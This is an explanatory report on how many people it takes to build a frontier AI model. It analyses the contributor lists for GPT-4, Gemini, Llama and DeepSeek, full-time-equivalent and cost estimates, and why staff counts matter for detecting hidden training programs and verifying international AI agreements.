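# How many people it takes to build a frontier AI model, and how many a secret program would have to keep silent

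## What it takes to build a frontier model and who gets counted

A frontier model is an AI model that, at its release, is among the most capable in the world or among those trained with the most computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra were both frontier models. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets them automatically by processing trillions of words of text on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

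Estimates of how many people it takes to build a frontier model range from about ten to many thousands, mostly because the people making them count different things. The number matters to anyone who worries about secret AI development, because a state or company that trained a frontier model in hiding would have to keep everyone who knew quiet.

### The work, from chips to finished model

Frontier companies publish little about how they divide the labour. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes nearly everything about its own models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives dates, chip counts and failures for each stage of the work. The largest model it describes has 32 billion parameters and is well below the frontier, but the stages come in much the same order as they do for a frontier model.

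A developer first has to buy or rent chips, house them in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling, and wire them together so that they can work on one computation. Procurement staff, construction crews, electricians and network engineers do this work, and few of them need to know anything about neural networks. A developer that rents from a cloud company shifts most of this work to that company. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire.

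Data engineers and researchers meanwhile collect the training data, which they measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The Olmo team gathered web pages, computer code and academic PDFs, converted the PDFs to plain text and removed duplicates. This left a pool of 9 trillion tokens, from which they drew a mix of about 6 trillion. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face's account of training a small model, says data curation affects the result more than clever design does. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, suggests that curating data probably takes most of the working hours in a training project, because people are largely idle while watching the chips run.

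Before the expensive final training run, researchers run experiments called ablations, in which they train many small models that differ in one respect to learn which design and data work best. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. These experiments take up far more of the budget than outsiders tend to assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Denain and Wu (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, puts the final runs at 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating data with other models, and on models they never released.

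In pre-training, the first and longest stage of the run, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole dataset. For Olmo 3, this took about nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on a smaller and better dataset ("mid-training") and one on long documents. This work takes engineers who can split one computation across many chips without wasting most of their capacity.

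Post-training then turns a predictor of text into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers first show the model examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse ones, and finally let it attempt problems and reward it for success, a method called reinforcement learning. The Olmo team spent nine days on this stage, running each step several times with different settings because it is hard to predict from theory which will work. At large companies, separate groups handle reasoning, the model's character and the versions sold to other businesses, so post-training occupies more specialists than pre-training does.

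Evaluation runs alongside all of this. Some researchers do little except build tests, and the team runs every saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) through them before deciding what to try next. Infrastructure engineers are busy at every stage keeping the cluster of linked chips working. One set of post-training runs for Olmo 3 should have taken 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable, and the reinforcement learning lost at least one day out of five. Hugging Face restarted its own pre-training run after a trillion tokens.

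Olmo 3 took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, and the chip time cost about $2.75 million. Its report lists 67 authors, 30 of them as core contributors. The 56 days don't include the research that produced the training recipe, and the author list doesn't show how long anyone worked, so the total labor can't be calculated by multiplying 67 people by 56 days.

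### Four counts of the same project

An invented company makes the difficulty easier to see. It employs 1,200 people and spends one year building a model.

The number of people credited in a model's technical report is the easiest count to find and the source of most figures in public discussion, such as the 25 people that Cottier and colleagues give for GPT-3 and the 941 for Gemini. Counting entries can overstate the number of people, because many lists group contributors by role and the same person can appear under several. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, has 58 entries for core contributors to pre-training, mid-training and post-training data, but these belong to only 35 people, seven of whom appear at all three stages. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Japanese project, has even more overlap. Its 44 entries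 belong to 17 people, one of whom, Takashi Kodama, appears in ten of the eleven categories.

Contributor lists can also undercount the people involved. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (Modi, Veerubhotla et al., 2025), a Google report on AI tutoring, states that it names only direct contributors to the report and that it covers a small part of a wider effort. It thanks the company's computing and child-safety teams as groups, naming two individuals.

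At the invented company, 40 of the 200 worked only on the model all year, 60 gave it half their time, and the remaining 100 gave it a tenth. That makes 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person employed full time. Because the project lasted a year, it also took 80 person-years; with the same staffing over two years, it would have taken 160. This is the right number for working out the labour cost, but it is a poor guide to secrecy, because the 100 people who gave a tenth of their time count as only ten FTE, even though any of them could leak the project.

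The company employs 1,200 people, most of whom sell the product, support customers, write contracts or run the models already on the market. The Interconnects article, which draws on private conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, reports that most employees at leading AI companies work outside modelling research, and that core modelling teams stay small while the companies around them grow. Total headcount is therefore a bad proxy for the number of people who train models, though journalists often have no other figure to use.

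The last count is hypothetical. It is the smallest team that could produce the same model again. For example, the company's best engineers might believe that twelve of them could do it, given the finished recipe, the code, the cleaned data and a working cluster. No document records such a number. It is somebody's judgement, and it depends on how much the team receives ready-made. The well-known claim that five to ten people could rebuild GPT-4 is a count of this type.

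The same project can therefore be counted as 200, 80, 1,200 or 12 people, and all four counts are correct. None of them includes the 300 technicians, guards and electricians who work for the firm that owns the data centre. Cottier and colleagues also exclude operations staff and data-centre employees from their estimate of research and development staff, which covers researchers, engineers and managers. Even a count of the whole workforce can therefore be lower than the number of people who come near a training run.

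### Repeating, catching up and advancing

Staffing also depends on how much the team already knows when it starts.

Repeating a known recipe takes the fewest people. Hugging Face estimates that two or three could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. That estimate assumes enough computing power and covers only pre-training; post-training, other languages and images each require a few more people. Tülu 3, a post-training project at the Allen Institute, had more than 20 authors and ran for over four months. The Interconnects article estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach now that it is public. It also gives a rule of thumb that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. These estimates come from people who have trained models, but nobody seems to have tested them by having such a small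 team do the work.

Catching up to a recent model is harder, because its developer has usually not published its methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three things a company with less computing power can do: invent better methods than the leaders, work out and copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Only the first can put the company ahead, but the other two narrow the gap, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold.

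The spending figures suggest that companies following others still experiment a great deal. They give only faint support to the idea that followers can skip most of the experiments. MiniMax did put a larger share of its computing budget into final runs than OpenAI, as that idea predicts, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's own falls to about 12% if one leaves its video models out of the final runs. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, with three companies and wide error bars. A team that knows a method exists must still work out how to use it on its own data and chips, which takes researchers as well as engineers.

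A company advancing the frontier has no recipe to follow. It must test many plausible directions, often at considerable scale, because ideas that succeed in small models can fail in large ones. People with the right skills are scarce. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, as long as humans remain the main drivers of the research. Adding staff helps with only some of the work. The Interconnects article describes data acquisition and the building of tests as easy to spread over more people, but says the final decisions about a model's design and data pass through a bottleneck that seems impossible to widen. Past a certain size, extra people in a training organization mostly add noise.

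A government that wanted a secret copy of a year-old model would therefore have a very different hiring problem from one that wanted to overtake every company in the world.

### Why the number of people matters for secrecy

A hidden program is an effort to train a frontier model that its organizers conceal from other states, inspectors or the public. They have to hide both buildings and people, and bigger buildings are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so they leave fewer traces of other kinds. Research is even harder to see from above because, as Scher points out, chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with much of a physical footprint.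 Even when satellites find nothing, staff can expose a program in several ways.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies partly on the possibility that people inside a secret training run will fear what they are building and report it. They could reveal an unmonitored run, an undeclared cluster or forbidden research. Scher would add incentives, including asylum for the informant's family and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs, and interviews of AI staff by inspectors, as highly feasible within a year. An engineer in a closed military town might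 not be able to reach such a channel.

A foreign intelligence service can also recruit staff members. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, defines espionage as the collection of secret information by case officers from foreign agents. He expects AI to make these human sources more valuable because it will fill other channels with noise and disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. A larger staff gives a recruiter more people to approach, and recruiting one may be enough.

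Or they can give something away by mistake. Researchers keep notes on their ideas and experiments because the work is difficult without them, and Scher observes that this often leaves a paper trail that a search could find. Hiring and chip rentals show up in financial records. A specialist who stops publishing may also attract attention.

Organizers can reduce the risk of a leak through compartmentalization, which means dividing the work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. An electrician who wires a hall of servers, for example, may never learn what the servers compute. Mathematical models of secrecy count only knowing participants, the people who understand that the program is training a frontier model. The models combine that count with a leak rate, the assumed chance that one such person exposes the secret in a given year. But compartmentalization also slows research.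 The Interconnects article advises training teams to avoid information silos because people need to build quickly on one another's results, which they can't do if they are walled off from each other.

Inspectors could also use headcount directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a country would present its relevant AI employees for confidential meetings with foreign verifiers. Among other things, the verifiers would check whether the claimed number of employees was roughly standard for the role. A country that hid part of its staff would report too few, but verifiers could notice this only if they knew the normal number.

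## Contributor lists for GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek

An inspector who wanted to know how many people normally work on a frontier model would probably start at the back of the technical reports, where some developers name each model's contributors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND and several co-authors counted the distinct names for three models, excluding outside collaborators. The last column gives the totals that Cottier and colleagues used to estimate staff costs.

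| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Core share | Total in Cottier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 30% | 284 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 42% | not counted |
| Gemini (Google) | 712 | 1,254 | 57% | 941 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Google released Gemini that December, and Meta published its Llama 3 report in July 2024. The three models were in roughly the same class, so Google probably did not need eight times as many central people as OpenAI. Google seems to apply the label "core" more broadly, using it for more than half of its contributors, while OpenAI uses it for fewer than a third. Baker and colleagues warn that the companies define the categories differently. Estimating the size of the job therefore requires looking at who is on each list and why.

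### GPT-4: names with job titles

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training method and data make-up, but is far more open about the staff. Its contributor list has six areas of work and a section for additional contributions. Each area starts with the core contributors, nearly all with a specific job, such as "throughput lead" or "uptime and stability lead", followed by longer lists of names for each task.

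Many people appear under several tasks. The table below counts each person once per area, and its last column counts only people who did not appear in an earlier row.

| Area | Core contributors | People named | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 18 | 68 | 68 |
| Long context (handling long documents) | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Vision (reading images) | 14 | 38 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 23 | 71 | 50 |
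| Evaluation and analysis | 14 | 128 | 68 |
| Deployment | 19 | 68 | 40 |
| Additional contributions | none | 84 | 34 |

The core column adds up to 92, but seven people hold core roles in two areas, so it covers 85 people, the number Baker and colleagues found. The last column adds up to 279.

Pre-training alone has 125 entries for 68 people. OpenAI names 36 of them under data, 15 under optimization and architecture, 14 under the software that spreads training across many chips, 10 under scaling the cluster and 8 under checking that the hardware computes correctly. It also names 24 under "training run babysitting", which meant watching the run and fixing it when something broke. Data is the only pre-training credit for 26 of the 68. Two of those 26 also appear under legal work, presumably because OpenAI licensed some of its data from other companies and needed people to handle the contracts.

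Combining similar work across areas gives 33 people on infrastructure for pre-training and vision, and about 38 on training runs, including the reinforcement-learning runs at the end. Data is by far the largest job, with 77 people across pre-training, vision and post-training. That is more than half of the 137 who had any part in building the model, which fits the Interconnects newsletter's suggestion that curating data takes most of the working hours, although the number of names on a list is a poor measure of hours.

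Post-training, which OpenAI lists under reinforcement learning and alignment, involved 71 people, about as many as pre-training. Of these, 27 worked on the model's safety or on teaching it when to refuse a request. A separate trust and safety group of 15, listed under deployment, wrote the rules for customers, built tools to enforce them and responded to misuse.

Evaluation has the most names of any area because OpenAI invited people from all over the company to attack the model and look for failures. Its list of in-house adversarial testers has 64 entries for 62 people, since two names appear twice, and includes people who otherwise did system administration. OpenAI gives no minimum contribution, so an hour of trying to trick the model may have been enough to be listed.

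OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4 has no heading for management. Some managers, such as the heads of the optimization and dataset teams, appear among the core contributors. The list credits six people, including Sam Altman, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, under "additional contributions" without naming a task. The same section lists 14 people in communications, 6 in contracts and finance, and 4 lawyers.

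The headline figures of 85 and 287 include many people a secret program would not need. A government that trained a model for its own use would not need launch partners or web design. Without the people listed only under evaluation, deployment and additional contributions, GPT-4 has 137 contributors, 53 of them with a core role in building the model. Those figures are a bit too low, because any serious developer tests its models and somebody has to run the finished one.

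### Gemini: a model and a chatbot on one list

Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives job titles only to leads. It names 34 for the model itself. Eight led infrastructure and the shared code, six led work on text, images and audio, five led parts of post-training, and five led operations. Data had three leads, evaluation and tool use had two each, and safety, product and "ecosystem" had one each.

A second group of 44 leads, larger than the group for the model itself, worked on the Gemini App, the chatbot previously called Bard. Several of them belong in a count of model builders because they led ordinary post-training work on fine-tuning, factual accuracy or instruction following. Others led the work of serving the app to users or managed its schedule. Another 11 people led the whole program or its main technical divisions.

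Google's Gemini list doesn't give tasks for anyone below the leads. Google defines a core contributor as someone with "significant impact throughout the project" and a contributor as someone who was "partially involved", and it lists the names within each role in random order. The list therefore doesn't show how many of the 1,254 people worked on pre-training or data.

Google describes Gemini as a company-wide effort, with people from Google DeepMind, Google Research, the Bard and Assistant teams, Cloud and several other divisions. A researcher there can contribute one component and go back to other work, and the definition of a contributor is loose enough to include that researcher. OpenAI was a much smaller company in early 2023, which probably explains some of the difference between GPT-4's 287 contributors and Gemini's 1,254.

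### Llama: a list based on time

Meta used a different rule for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) defines core contributors as people who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project's runtime, and contributors as those who did so for at least a fifth. These are the only numerical thresholds in the American lists here, which makes the Llama 3 figures easier to interpret than the others.

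The Llama 3 contributor lists are still less precise than they look. Meta's rule is based on how much of the project's duration a person worked on it, but doesn't specify how much of each week they had to give. Someone who spent one day a week on Llama 3 from beginning to end could qualify as a core contributor. An engineer who worked on nothing else for two months of a year-long project would fall short of the required fifth and be left off the list, despite perhaps knowing a great deal about how the model works.

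Meta lists the names alphabetically by first name and gives no roles, so the list doesn't show how many of the 222 or the 307 others worked on data, infrastructure or other tasks.

*Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) lists 68 people: 13 leaders, 28 core contributors and 27 others. The list for Llama 3, a year later, was almost eight times as long. Much of that growth must reflect a larger team, since Llama 3 was a far larger project, with a biggest model of 405 billion parameters against 70 billion for Llama 2. But Meta also changed how it gave credit. The Llama 2 team thanked Ahmad Al-Dahle, an executive, for leadership and support without listing him as a contributor, but he is listed as a core contributor to Llama 3.

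Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4 when it came out, so the 68 names on its paper are weak evidence of how many people it took to build a frontier model in 2023. They are better evidence of how many it took to build a less capable model with a large company's computers and research staff.

### DeepSeek: researchers, annotators and business staff

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. The V3 report lists about 150 people in research and engineering, about 30 in data annotation and just under 20 in business and compliance. Annotators write or grade the examples a model learns from, and they don't need to understand how the training works. Asterisks mark the people who had left DeepSeek by the time the report came out.

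DeepSeek's total of about 200 is below GPT-4's 287, and its reputation for working with a tiny team rests partly on such comparisons. Most of the gap disappears when similar roles are compared, since DeepSeek lists 150 researchers and engineers, slightly more than the 137 people who helped build GPT-4. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's group also includes people who worked on evaluation and on the software for running the finished model. Still, the two most informative lists suggest a team of roughly 100 to 200 technical people. The much larger totals elsewhere come from lists that include more kinds of work or don't separate them.

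The R1 report lists 18 core contributors and, again, almost 200 names in all. R1 is V3 with further post-training, so the core group built on a model that their colleagues had already finished. Eighteen therefore understates how many people it would take to make R1 from scratch.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, uses publication records to trace where the more than 200 people credited on five DeepSeek papers had studied and worked. More than half had never left China to do either. Nearly a quarter had spent some time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. The study is mainly about the competition for talent, but it also gives evidence about staffing. Only about 30 people were credited on all five papers. The rest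 came and went between projects, so more people have worked on DeepSeek's models over the years than appear on any single list.

### What developers have published since

Newer contributor lists are longer and mostly less informative. OpenAI's next big model after GPT-4 already had a simpler list. *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer and colleagues, 2024) names leads for areas such as audio pre-training, audio post-training and visual perception, but puts the core contributors in one alphabetical block. Readers can see that four people led visual perception, but not how many worked for them.

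*Gemini 2.5* (2025) has the longest list. The technology website Ars Technica counted 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. The researcher David Ha noticed that the first letters of the first 43 names spell a message. Google evidently arranged those names to spell it, so their position at the top doesn't show how much those people contributed.

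The later report, with its 3,295 names, covers a family of models, and Google had by then put Gemini into many of its products, which gave more teams a reason to work on it. Without roles or thresholds for inclusion, readers can't separate that effect from real growth in the research staff. The total is therefore weak evidence that building a frontier model took more than twice as many people in 2025 as in 2023.

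Google's practice also varies from one report to the next. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), which covers a family of models that anyone can download, lists names alphabetically under the single heading "Contributors". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appears among the H's with no sign of his position. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) still marks out core contributors and lists eight leaders separately. Six of the core contributors share equal credit at the top, and about 80 people appear besides the leaders. The model converts text, images and other material into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It is much narrower than a frontier chatbot, but its contributor list is longer than Llama 2's.

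Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and described it in an announcement and in short technical summaries called model cards, but did not publish a full report like the one on Llama 3. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) is an independent synthesis of public material, not a Meta publication, although it looks like a full report and has an author list in an appendix. That list is therefore not a reliable source for counting Meta's staff.

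Anthropic issued its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 under the company's name, without a list of contributors. Reports on some open projects, including the 2026 ones on K2-Horizon and LLM-jp-4, name who worked on individual stages. These projects help show how the labour divides, but neither team was building a model to compete with the best ones from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The best role-by-role evidence about an American frontier model is therefore still the GPT-4 list, which is more than three years old.

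### Why two counts of one report disagree

Cottier and colleagues count 284 contributors to GPT-4, while Baker and colleagues count 287. Variations in how names are written may explain the whole difference. OpenAI lists one tester as "Janko" in one place and "Janko Altenschmidt" in another. Daniel Mossing also appears as Dan, and Samuel Wolrich as Sam. Mario Saltarelli's surname is spelled two ways, and Michael Pokorny's name appears in three forms. A program that counts distinct strings would count each variant as a different person. Merging the variants brings the total to about 280, slightly below both published figures.

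Common names cause the opposite error. The name Fan Yang appears three times in the *Gemini* list, once among the core contributors and twice among the others. These could easily be three people, but a count of distinct names treats them as one.

Neither problem can explain the gap for Gemini, where the two counts differ by 313. Google revised the report after its first release, and the current version lists leads for the Gemini App, a name Google gave the chatbot in February 2024, two months after the original report. Cottier and colleagues probably counted an early version from before Google added the chatbot's teams, and Baker and colleagues a later one. Neither paper identifies the version, so this is an inference. If it is right, a quarter of the larger total comes from an editorial decision Google made after training the model.

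Cottier and colleagues count 25 contributors to GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4, but the GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. They don't explain the difference, though it hardly affects their conclusion that the number of contributors rose about tenfold between the two models.

### Names that don't belong and people who are missing

The lists include some people who shouldn't be counted when estimating the size of a training effort, and omit others who should. These errors don't cancel out, because they involve different kinds of people.

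Courtesy accounts for some of the extra names. Adding a colleague to a list has no real downside, and leaving one out can cause bad feeling, so developers have little reason to be strict. OpenAI's communications staff and lawyers worked on the release of GPT-4 and may well have known about the model before the public did, but they didn't help to train it. OpenAI also credits 14 people for "foundational" work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. That research was largely done before GPT-4 and served other models too.

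Contributor lists are also longer when a report covers several models. *Gemini* covers three sizes, from Ultra for the hardest tasks to Nano for phones, and the Llama 3 report also covers a family of models. Someone who worked only on shrinking the phone model counts the same as someone who designed the largest. A secret program would probably want one model and could do without the others, except as experiments.

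The largest group missing from the lists is probably the people who build and run the computers. OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure but names none of its staff. Google, though it owns its data centres, also thanks a dozen teams collectively, including those for facilities, server operations and the "ML Supercomputer". It thanks more than 100 other people by name without listing them as contributors. Baker and colleagues add that the lists probably omit people who build and maintain data centres, employees of suppliers and some of the developers' own product staff.

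Contributor lists rarely include contractors. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with earlier models by having human labellers choose their preferred responses to 5,214 prompts from users. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* credits product managers and an operations manager for human data, but not the labellers. DeepSeek's V3 report, unusually, lists its annotators as a separate group.

Headcounts usually exclude outside testers, although they are named in print. OpenAI thanks 41 people from outside the company who tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, some of them at early stages of its development. Baker and colleagues reasonably leave them out because they weren't staff. But each of them knew the model existed before the public did, so a list of employees doesn't include everyone who could have revealed it.

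Finally, a contributor list can omit people who left the company before the model's release. OpenAI developed its version of training on human ratings in a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-4 used that work, but at least six of the paper's 20 authors are missing from the GPT-4 list, including Paul Christiano, who had helped to invent the technique and had left the company in 2021. Other lists do include former employees. The *GPT-4o System Card* names Andrej Karpathy as a core contributor although he had left OpenAI a few months before the model's release, and DeepSeek lists former employees with an asterisk.

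GPT-3's author list is a better guide to how fast a team can turn over. Of the 31 people on it, 18 appear again on the GPT-4 list three years later, and one more, Melanie Subbiah, appears among the outside testers. By the end of 2022, at least seven of the others were publishing research at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. All seven knew how OpenAI had trained its best model of 2020 and took that knowledge to a competitor. A hidden program might keep its staff longer, but one that lasted several years would have to worry about its former members as well as its current ones.

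## Converting names into full-time work

An engineer who spent two years on GPT-4 and a lawyer who checked one contract for it would each count as one name on the contributor list. To estimate what a frontier model's staff cost, Cottier and colleagues converted names into working time for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

### The formula

Their estimate of staff cost is a product of four numbers:

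staff cost = contributors × share of full time × years of development × annual pay

Multiplying the first two gives full-time equivalents, and multiplying the first three gives person-years. Only the number of contributors comes from a direct count. For each of the others, Cottier and colleagues chose a plausible range and drew random values from it by computer, which produces a spread of results instead of a single figure. They used log-normal distributions, which suit positive quantities known only to within some factor. Under such a distribution, the true value is as likely to be less than half the middle estimate as more than double it.

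For every model except Gemini, their estimate of the share of full time had a median of 20% and a 90% range of 5% to 80%. With a five-day week, the median is one day a week and the range is one day a month to four days a week.

They estimated pay by combining figures for Google software engineers with figures for researchers, engineers and managers across AI companies. They added taxes, benefits and company shares to base salaries of about $150,000. The median total is $330,000 a year, with a 90% range of $210,000 to $690,000. Most of that spread comes from the shares, which are especially hard to value at a young company such as early OpenAI.

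The paper defines the length of development as the time from the first experiments to publication, but it doesn't give the length assumed for any model, so the person-years are harder to recover than the full-time equivalents.

### Person-years for three models

For GPT-4, 284 names at 20% make about 57 full-time equivalents. At the ends of the range, the same names make 14 or 227.

GPT-4's development has at least two reasonable start dates. When OpenAI announced the model in March 2023, it said it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run of the new system. Development took one year and 57 person-years if counted from the test run, or two years and 114 person-years if counted from the start of the rebuilding.

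The cost figures suggest that Cottier and colleagues assumed about the longer period. They put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, counting only the value the chips lost while in use. Across their four models, hardware makes up 47–64% of the total cost and staff 29–49%, so GPT-4's staff must have cost about $41 million to $94 million. At $330,000 per person per year, that pays for roughly 125 to 285 person-years. A team of 57 full-time equivalents would need a little over two years for the low estimate and five years for the high one. Five years is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, so the lower end is more likely. This is a rough reconstruction from medians.

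GPT-3's 25 names convert to five full-time equivalents, with a range of one to 20. By the same steps, its $4 million hardware cost implies five to 13 person-years, or one to two and a half years of work for a team of five.

Gemini Ultra needs different treatment because Cottier and colleagues gave each type of contributor a different share. They assumed a median of about 1% of full-time work for the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors", who together make only about four full-time equivalents. They don't publish the shares for the other 513, but their cost figures allow an estimate. They put the final training run at $30 million, assume that all the computing for a model typically costs 2.2 times as much as the final run, and attribute 49% of Gemini's total cost to staff. That works out at about $63 million for staff, or 190 person-years. On average, the 513 gave a little over a third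 of their time if development took one year, or a bit less than a fifth if it took two.

| Model | Names | Full-time equivalents | Person-years implied by the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25 | 5 (1–20) | 5–13 |
| GPT-4 | 284 | 57 (14–227) | 125–285, probably near the low end |
| Gemini Ultra | 941 | about 95–190, for two years or one | about 190 |

The ranges for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are wide because 20% is a guess about the average contributor's share. If we instead draw a separate share for each of GPT-4's 284 people, the high and low draws largely cancel out and the total almost always falls between 73 and 89. This narrow range would be misleading, because outsiders don't know the average.

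### Is one day a week about right?

Cottier and colleagues judged the range of 5% to 80% from the number and type of contributors in each report. No developer has published timesheets that could confirm it.

If GPT-4's 85 core contributors worked on it half time and the other 199 gave it a tenth of their time, the total would be 62 full-time equivalents, close to the 57 that results from assuming everyone gave 20%. If the core contributors worked on it four days a week and the others one, the total would be 108. The middle estimate therefore looks reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

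The list for Llama 3 suggests a higher share. If Meta's thresholds of two-thirds and a fifth referred to working hours, the 529 people would amount to at least 209 full-time equivalents, an average of about 40% each. But the thresholds refer to the project's duration, so the true figure could be much lower.

A flat share also doesn't distinguish the people who built the model from everyone else. Only 137 of the people on the GPT-4 list had any part in building it. Counted at 20%, the same share as the communications staff, they would make 27 full-time equivalents. They presumably gave GPT-4 more of their time than the lawyers did, and at half time they would make 69.

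The 1% figure for Gemini's ordinary contributors is the boldest guess, since it amounts to two or three working days a year. Google defines these contributors as "partially involved", which could mean three days or three months. The phrase seems to be a standard formula, since Google used nearly the same wording a few months later for an image generator in *Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer and colleagues, 2024). Cottier and colleagues say their labour estimate for Gemini may still be too high.

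The length of the list also affects the estimate. If each name counts as a flat 20% of a full-time worker, the 941 names in the earlier Gemini count make 188 full-time equivalents, and the 1,254 in the later count make 251. The estimate rises by 63 because the list is longer, even if nobody did any more work on the model. Neither figure includes operations and data-centre staff.

### People against chips

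In these estimates, staff cost nearly as much as chips. They account for 29–49% of development costs including equity, and 19–33% without it. Gemini has the highest staff share, which Cottier and colleagues consider unusual, partly because Google makes its own chips and gets them cheaply. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of contributors rose elevenfold and hardware costs rose more than twentyfold, but the staff share barely changed. The method uses the same pay and fraction of time for both models, so Cottier and colleagues must have assumed that GPT-4 took about twice as long to develop.

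Nobody seems to have published a comparable labour estimate for a newer model. The newer figures are for whole companies, and they show chips pulling ahead. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that computing cost Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. The underlying figures from Epoch AI allow a rough comparison with the 2024 paper if one sets aside the cost of serving customers:

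| Company and period | Research computing | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at most 41% |

The staff column includes people in sales and administration, so the share for researchers and engineers must be lower. For Anthropic, the column also includes all other non-computing costs, which Epoch AI couldn't separate from pay.

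The 2024 estimates probably also left out many experiments. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run. The shares that Denain and Wu report for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply that total research spending on computing was between four and ten times the cost of the final runs. If GPT-4's computing cost ten times as much as its final run, it would come to $400 million, and staff would be only 10–20% of the total cost. That multiple is too high for a single model, because company-wide spending includes research for later models and for models that never came out. People also had to run the extra experiments, and some of them may not be on any contributor list. The actual labour could therefore be higher than the formula gives, even if its share of the cost is lower.

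Cottier and colleagues warned against extrapolating the staff share to future models, and an inspector who estimated a hidden program's staff from the size of its data centre would be making that mistake. Computing budgets have grown too much since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year at that rate, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If staff were still 29% of the total, they would cost about $16 billion a year, enough for some 50,000 full-time people at the 2024 paper's median pay, which is as many as Scher's estimate of relevant researchers allows for the entire world. Much of this computing serves customers, but even a quarter of it would imply more than 12,000 people.

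The evidence conflicts on whether organizers could make do with fewer researchers by buying more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, compared headcount, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between people and chips. Their first model gives 2.6, meaning that a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing goes with 2.6% more computing per employee, so chips would replace people easily. Their second model accounts for experiments getting more expensive as frontier models grow. Its estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions. The data aren't good enough to show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and the headcounts don't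 separate researchers from product staff.

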